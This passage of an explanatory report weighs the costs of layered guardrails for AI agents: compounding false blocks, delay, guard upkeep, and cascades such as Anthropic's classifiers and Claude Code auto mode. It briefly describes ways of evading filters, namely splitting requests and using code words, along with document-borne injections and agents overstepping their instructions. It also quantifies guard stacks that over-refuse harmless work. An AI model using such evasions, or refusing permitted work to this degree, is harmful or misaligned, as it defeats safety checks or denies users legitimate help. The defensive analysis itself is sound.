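IntegrityGuard needs a record of what each agent did, and MAS-Guard's local guards need access to each agent's run. If the shop hands the return shipment to a courier company's agent, it won't have either for that agent. The shop can see the messages it exchanges with the agent, but not the documents the agent reads or the tools the agent calls. Kachuee and colleagues call such an agent opaque.

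The ablation gives a rough idea of what the shop loses. With the system layer on and the local guards off, MAS-Guard runs only the external checks it could also apply to an opaque agent. Attack success with GPT-5.6-Terra was then 5.1% on the multi-agent benchmarks, almost as low as with everything on. On the single-agent benchmarks it was 36.2%, close to the 38.1% without any protection. An injection hidden in a document that the courier's agent reads would be a single-agent attack. The courier may have its own guards, but the shop can't verify them from the messages alone.

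Checks on messages also can't undo what an opaque agent has already done internally, as Kachuee and colleagues point out. If the courier's agent has passed Ann Reed's address to a subcontractor, blocking its reply to the shop doesn't take the address back. MAS-Guard also assumes that the software connecting the agents is trustworthy and under the owner's control, which may not be true when two companies connect their systems.

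In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments by how much authority the interacting parties share. When one organisation runs every agent, it can change any of them. When several organisations join a platform with agreed rules, each gives up some of that control, and their interests may conflict. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. Reid and colleagues conclude that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can reach, and that the remedies increasingly depend on shared agreements and public infrastructure.

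The choice between specialised guards and one global policy matters less at the boundary with the courier's system, because neither extends past it. The shop can still control what it sends, and a recipient check like RECONS could remove Ann Reed's phone number before the message leaves. The shop can also treat every reply as untrusted text. If the courier's agent falsely reports that a customer is owed $600, the shop's refund program would check the claim against the shop's own records and block the payment.

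## What each added guard costs

Every guard the kettle shop adds to stop thieves and leaks also checks honest customers' requests and sometimes blocks them. When any guard in a stack can block a request, each added guard lowers the miss rate but raises the false-block rate. It also adds delay and maintenance work.

### False blocks add up over a run

Suppose each of n guards wrongly blocks a share f of harmless events, and their errors are independent. The chance that a harmless run of s steps meets at least one block is

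1 − (1 − f)^(n × s)

Five guards that each wrongly block 2% of harmless steps together block 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, of them. A 20-step run goes through 100 checks, so 87% of harmless runs hit at least one block.

| Guards at each step | False-block rate of each guard | Harmless steps blocked | Harmless 20-step runs with a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2% | 2% | 33% |
| Five | 2% | 9.6% | 87% |
| Five | 0.5% | 2.5% | 39% |
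| Five | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% |

These figures depend on how many checks run, regardless of who wrote the policy. The shop is in the first row if it has five specialised guards but sends each event only to the one that fits, while a company that enforces one global policy with five filters at every step is in the second.

Guards wrongly block fewer runs when their errors overlap. If all five guards wrongly blocked exactly the same 2% of events, the stack would block 2% of steps and 33% of runs. But shared errors make the stack weaker against attacks. Wrongful blocks may also cluster in a few unusual runs, such as those of a customer who pays with her husband's card, so that fewer runs are affected.

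Different guards will probably wrongly flag some of the same steps, because certain harmless steps look risky to any guard. Zheng and colleagues sorted the 307 harmless cases that their guard, StepGuard, had wrongly flagged. In 43.6% of them the agent had used a sensitive tool for a legitimate purpose, and in another 25.7% it had met something suspicious and handled it safely. In the shop, wrong blocks would therefore probably affect refunds and address changes, the steps customers care about most, more than order lookups.

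A wrong block doesn't always end a run, since an agent that learns the reason can often try something else. Still, even exact rules can wrongly flag a large share of runs. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study of formal monitors, programs that check recorded runs against precisely stated rules. The monitors caught most attacks but also raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs.

### Seven safeguards and 100 harmless prompts

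Alotaibi and Ahmed built a stack of seven safeguards around a chatbot and measured its false refusals on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. They counted a false refusal whenever the user got no answer, whether a safeguard blocked the prompt or the chatbot declined.

| Set-up | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Chatbot with no safeguards | 8% |
| Either text filter | 8% |
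| Probe on an early layer | 15% |
| Majority vote over altered copies | 20% |
| Probe on a middle layer | 26% |
| Guard model | 26% |
| Added instruction that encourages refusals | 39% |
| All seven, predicted from separate tests | 60% |
| All seven, measured together | 83% |

The predicted 60% is the share of prompts that at least one safeguard refused when it ran alone. If the refusals had been independent, that share would have been 81%, so the safeguards reject many of the same harmless prompts. Part of this overlap comes from the 8% of prompts that the chatbot refuses without any safeguard, which every safeguard's figure includes.

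The assembled stack lost the whole benefit of the overlap. It refused all 60 prompts that some safeguard had refused alone, plus 23 that none of them had. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to the two safeguards that change how the chatbot answers. One adds an instruction that makes the chatbot more cautious. The other, the majority method, then gives this more cautious chatbot several garbled copies of the prompt and goes with the majority. Together they produce refusals that neither produces alone. The probes also read the chatbot's internal activity after these changes, so their input differs from that in the separate tests.

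This stack would be a poor choice for the shop. The guard model alone stopped attacks about as well as all seven safeguards together, and adding the other six more than tripled the refusals.

Ordinary customers would see far fewer refusals, because these prompts deliberately resemble harmful ones. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals, the stack refused 99.5%, but the chatbot alone had already refused 16%. The result on thresholds probably generalises better. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each adjustable safeguard to block 1% of a collection of general instructions. At that setting, the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the harmless counterparts, so a vendor's advertised false-block rate holds only for traffic like the traffic the vendor tested.

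### Delay

Running checks in parallel doesn't always save much time. Suppose the shop runs a pattern check that takes 5 milliseconds, a small classifier that takes 90, and a large model that reasons for 900. They add 995 milliseconds to a step in sequence and 900, the time of the slowest, in parallel. Over 20 steps the customer waits about 20 seconds in sequence and 18 in parallel. The gain is small because one guard takes most of the time, as it did in the NVIDIA stack that added half a second to each answer. Another small guard would add almost no time.

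Parallel checks still use at least as much computing as sequential ones, because every guard starts work even if another is about to block. They are also more exposed to occasional slowdowns. If each of five guards is slow on 1% of checks, independently of the others, at least one is slow on 4.9% of steps, and 63% of 20-step runs include a slow step.

### Guardrails on a household robot

When a guard runs affects both its delay and its false alarms. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six guardrails on an agent that controls a simulated household robot, using 300 safe tasks and 300 dangerous instructions disguised with five kinds of jailbreak. Perception-stage checks read the instruction before the agent plans anything, planning-stage checks read the finished plan, and control-stage checks inspect each action just before the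 robot performs it.

The table shows results for an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2, with guardrails that read only text. Task time is a multiple of the time the unguarded agent took on safe tasks.

| Guardrail | Stage | Dangerous instructions carried out | Safe tasks blocked | Task time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 41.9% | – | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Perception | 17.7% | 2.7% | at most 2.2 |
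| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Planning | 20.2% | 18.4% | 0.9 |
| EMBGuard | Perception | 17.5% | 18.1% | at most 2.2 |
| EMBGuard | Planning | 18.2% | 26.8% | at most 2.2 |
| MADRA | Perception | 24.6% | 5.7% | 4.7 |
| RoboGuard | Planning | 23.7% | 3.3% | 15.1 |
| AgentSpec | Control | 31.6% | 3.7% | slightly above 1 |
| RoboSafe | Control | 15.1% | 74.9% | 20.4 |

Two of the guardrails, Llama Guard and EMBGuard, ran at both the perception and the planning stage. Both raised more false alarms at the planning stage, where Llama Guard's rate was nearly seven times its rate at the perception stage. Neither was better at preventing harm at that stage. Wang and colleagues suggest that the false alarms increased because detailed plans are full of action verbs that look risky out of context. A plan for making soup, for example, might include picking up a knife and switching on the stove.

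This result favours early checks only for attacks that arrive in the user's instruction, as all of these did. An early check would miss the planted delivery note.

The slowdown depended mostly on how the guardrail made its decisions. Wang and colleagues timed the guardrails separately with GPT-4o as the agent's model. AgentSpec, which only applies rules, took practically no time but also prevented the least harm. Llama Guard and EMBGuard, which make one call to a small trained model, took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per task. RoboGuard, which uses a language model to adapt its rules to each scene, took 7.6 seconds. MADRA, which has several agents debate the instruction, took 9.7 seconds, and RoboSafe, which has a language model reason about every action, took 22.8. With GPT-4o, these last three made safe tasks take 2.7 to 4.5 times as long, a much smaller slowdown than with DeepSeek. The slowdown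 measured on one agent therefore doesn't reliably predict the slowdown on another.

Blocked tasks end early, so the time figures make any guardrail that blocks many tasks look faster than it is. This explains how Llama Guard at the planning stage could appear to speed the agent up. RoboSafe prevented the most harm with both models, but with GPT-4o it blocked 91% of safe tasks. The agent completed only 11% of safe tasks, compared with 65% without a guardrail.

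### Risk, usefulness and delay

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, put these costs into one formal scheme. Let y be the model's answer, y′ the version that leaves the guardrail, U a score for how useful an answer is, and Δt the time the guardrail adds. The scheme has three quantities:

- Residual risk is P(accept | y′ is harmful), which is the miss rate.
- Loss of utility is E[U(y) − U(y′)], the average drop in usefulness.
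- Loss of usability combines P(reject | y′ is safe), which is the false-block rate, with the average delay E[Δt].

Loss of utility includes damage that a guard does without falsely blocking anything. For example, if a guard deletes every address from the shop's closing email, the email still goes out, but the customer no longer knows where to send the broken kettle.

Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that any attempt to reduce residual risk must increase one of the two losses. They tested 22 guardrail set-ups on five collections of attacks and five of harmless prompts, and scored them with a weighted version of F1. Their results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model used as a guard, fit the hypothesis well. When they asked it to reason step by step instead of just giving a verdict, its score on very long jailbreak prompts rose from 0.55 to 0.77, while its scores on the other attacks changed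 by less than 0.03. Its score on harmless prompts that look harmful fell from 0.87 to 0.86, and the average check on an attack took 8.6 seconds instead of 2.2.

Other results in the same tables don't fit a strict reading of the trade-off. One commercial guardrail, from Enkrypt AI, scored higher than another, from Guardrails AI, on all ten collections and was about seven times as fast. Kumar and colleagues all work at Enkrypt AI, so the ranking needs independent confirmation, but their scheme allows for a guard that is better in every respect. The trade-off applies when a company makes an existing guard stricter or adds guards that can each block. A company that replaces a poor guard with a good one may avoid it.

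### Upkeep and retraining

With more guards, a company has more policies that can drift apart, as they did at eBay. A gateway like the one Red Hat promotes helps with the drift, but each guard model behind it still needs its own tests.

The number of tests grows quickly with each added guard because guards interact. A stack of seven has 21 pairs, and changing one guard could alter the behaviour of the whole stack. Replacing the agent's model can also require changes to the guards. When Alotaibi and Ahmed moved their stack to a second chatbot, they had to retrain both probes, which read the chatbot's internal activity. The three safeguards that judge only the prompt blocked exactly the same share of attacks as before.

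Retraining can break a guard. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) further trained three published guard models on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its replies for words that signal a refusal.

| Guard model | Refusals before retraining | After ordinary retraining | After retraining with the remedy |
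|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0, 2 billion parameters (IBM) | 17 of 20 | 0 | 15 |
| WildGuard | 7 of 20 | 1 | 4 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters (Meta) | 1 of 20 | 3 | 5 |

Granite Guardian stopped refusing altogether, but it didn't help with the harmful requests either. The test couldn't classify its replies. Hossain and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' internal activity, where harmful and harmless prompts normally form two separate groups. In Granite Guardian, the distance between the groups' centres fell from 12.2 to zero. They think guards are fragile because their knowledge of harm is concentrated in a few internal directions, which further training can easily overwrite.

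The remedy adds a penalty to the training objective:

total loss = task loss + λ × safety loss

The safety loss grows as the model's internal activity on 80 sample prompts, half of them harmful, moves away from the original model's along the directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts. Directions that matter more for the separation count more. The weight λ rises when the new task conflicts with safety and falls when the two agree. With the penalty, the distance in Granite Guardian recovered to 11.4.

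The refusal counts are weak evidence on their own, since the test has only 20 prompts. The scoring also may not suit every guard. Llama Guard refused only one prompt before any retraining, probably because it is built to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and seldom uses the words of a refusal. Alpaca is also an odd choice of training data because it teaches a model to follow instructions, whereas a company would normally retrain a guard on events labelled safe or unsafe. A distance of exactly zero suggests that the training broke Granite Guardian as a whole, rather than only weakening its ability to detect harm.

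A larger test of WildGuard on four public collections of harmful requests is more convincing. Attack success, as judged by another guard model, rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary retraining and fell to 3.6% with the remedy. However, attacks about physical harm, none of which had succeeded before, succeeded 10% of the time with the remedy. Hossain and colleagues attribute this to too few sample prompts on that subject.

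The risk applies to both approaches. A company with five specialised guards has to retest five models after every update. Using one general guard reduces that to one model, but an update that ruins it removes protection everywhere.

### A cheap check first

Advocates of layers have a good reply to the objection that false blocks add up with each guard. A company can use a cascade, which runs a lightweight check on every event and sends only the flagged events to a stronger check for the final decision. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper, traces this approach to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a quick step discarded most of the picture and left only the doubtful parts for more intensive analysis.

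A cascade blocks an event only if both checks flag it, so it reverses the effect on the two errors, with fewer false alarms and more missed attacks. Of the shop's 1,000 refund messages, 40 contain an injection. Suppose the first check misses 5% of attacks and flags 10% of honest messages, while the stronger second check misses 5% and flags 2%, and that their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Attacks missed, of 40 | Honest messages blocked, of 960 | Messages the strong check reads |
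|---|---|---|---|
| Strong check alone | 2 | 19 | 1,000 |
| Stack, either check can block | 0.1 | 113 | 1,000 |
| Cascade | 4 | 2 | 134 |

If the strong check costs 20 times as much as the cheap one, the cascade costs less than a fifth as much as the strong check alone. It also misses twice as many attacks, since an attack needs to get past only one of the two checks. The shop can reduce these misses by making the cheap check more sensitive, because a wrong flag there only delays an honest customer briefly.

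*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic built a cascade of classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its Claude models. The older design classified the user's input and the model's output separately. Attackers got past it by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or by having the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals. Anthropic therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. This was safer but used 50% more compute, so the researchers put a smaller classifier in front, which sent about 10% of traffic on to the larger one.

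In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while it writes. The probe adds almost no computation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The system then decides from a weighted average of both scores.

| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Serious breaches per 1,000 attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
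|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Smaller classifier, then exchange classifier | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that added compute fell from 23.7% to about 1%, and refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%. The cascade accounts for the compute savings but for little of the fall in refusals. The 0.38% comes from the first published system, and Cunningham and colleagues' newer version of the same two-classifier design already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Adding the cascade barely changed that rate, and the final version refused slightly more than the one before it.

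The breach rates are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 successful attacks, so the differences among the last three systems could be due to chance. People outside the bounty programme also found jailbreaks that worked across many questions against the two-classifier version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Nobody found such a jailbreak against the final system in about 1,700 hours of trying.

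The probe and the external classifier also made less similar mistakes than two external classifiers did, which fits the earlier evidence that different methods share fewer misses. But probes vary widely in quality. Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes stopped almost no attacks on their main chatbot, whereas Anthropic's probe, which reads every layer of a far larger model, missed about 1.4% of recorded jailbreaks. Building a probe also requires access to the model's internals, so the shop couldn't add one to a model it rents.

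Anthropic's weapons filter judges conversations on one narrow subject, while its programming agent, Claude Code, uses a cascade to judge actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent normally asks the user to approve each command or file change, but people who click "approve" all day stop reading what they approve. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. According to BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?*, a fast filter that leans towards blocking outputs a single-token verdict, and a slower check reasons about whatever the filter flags.

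gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised Anthropic's tests, gives results for each stage. On 10,000 real tool calls the filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the full cascade wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the full cascade 17%. So the slower check cleared almost all the false alarms, but it also cleared some actions that the filter had rightly stopped. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the cascade missed 5.7%, according to BestHub.

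If the errors are independent, wrongly blocking 0.4% of harmless tool calls would mean at least one wrong block in 8% of harmless runs with 20 calls and 33% of those with 100. Claude Code reduces the harm by letting the agent try another way and asking the user only if the blocks continue. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends using auto mode in isolated environments, because the classifier may let some risky actions through.

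Always running cheap guards before strong ones may not be the best way to use them. *Circuits of LLM Classifiers* (2026) describes a method that chooses which classifiers to consult for each prompt, based on each one's cost and how much it is likely to add. On seven classification tasks, it achieved better combinations of cost and accuracy than cascades or routers. The method learns from labelled examples, so the shop would need a good record of past attacks and honest requests to use it.
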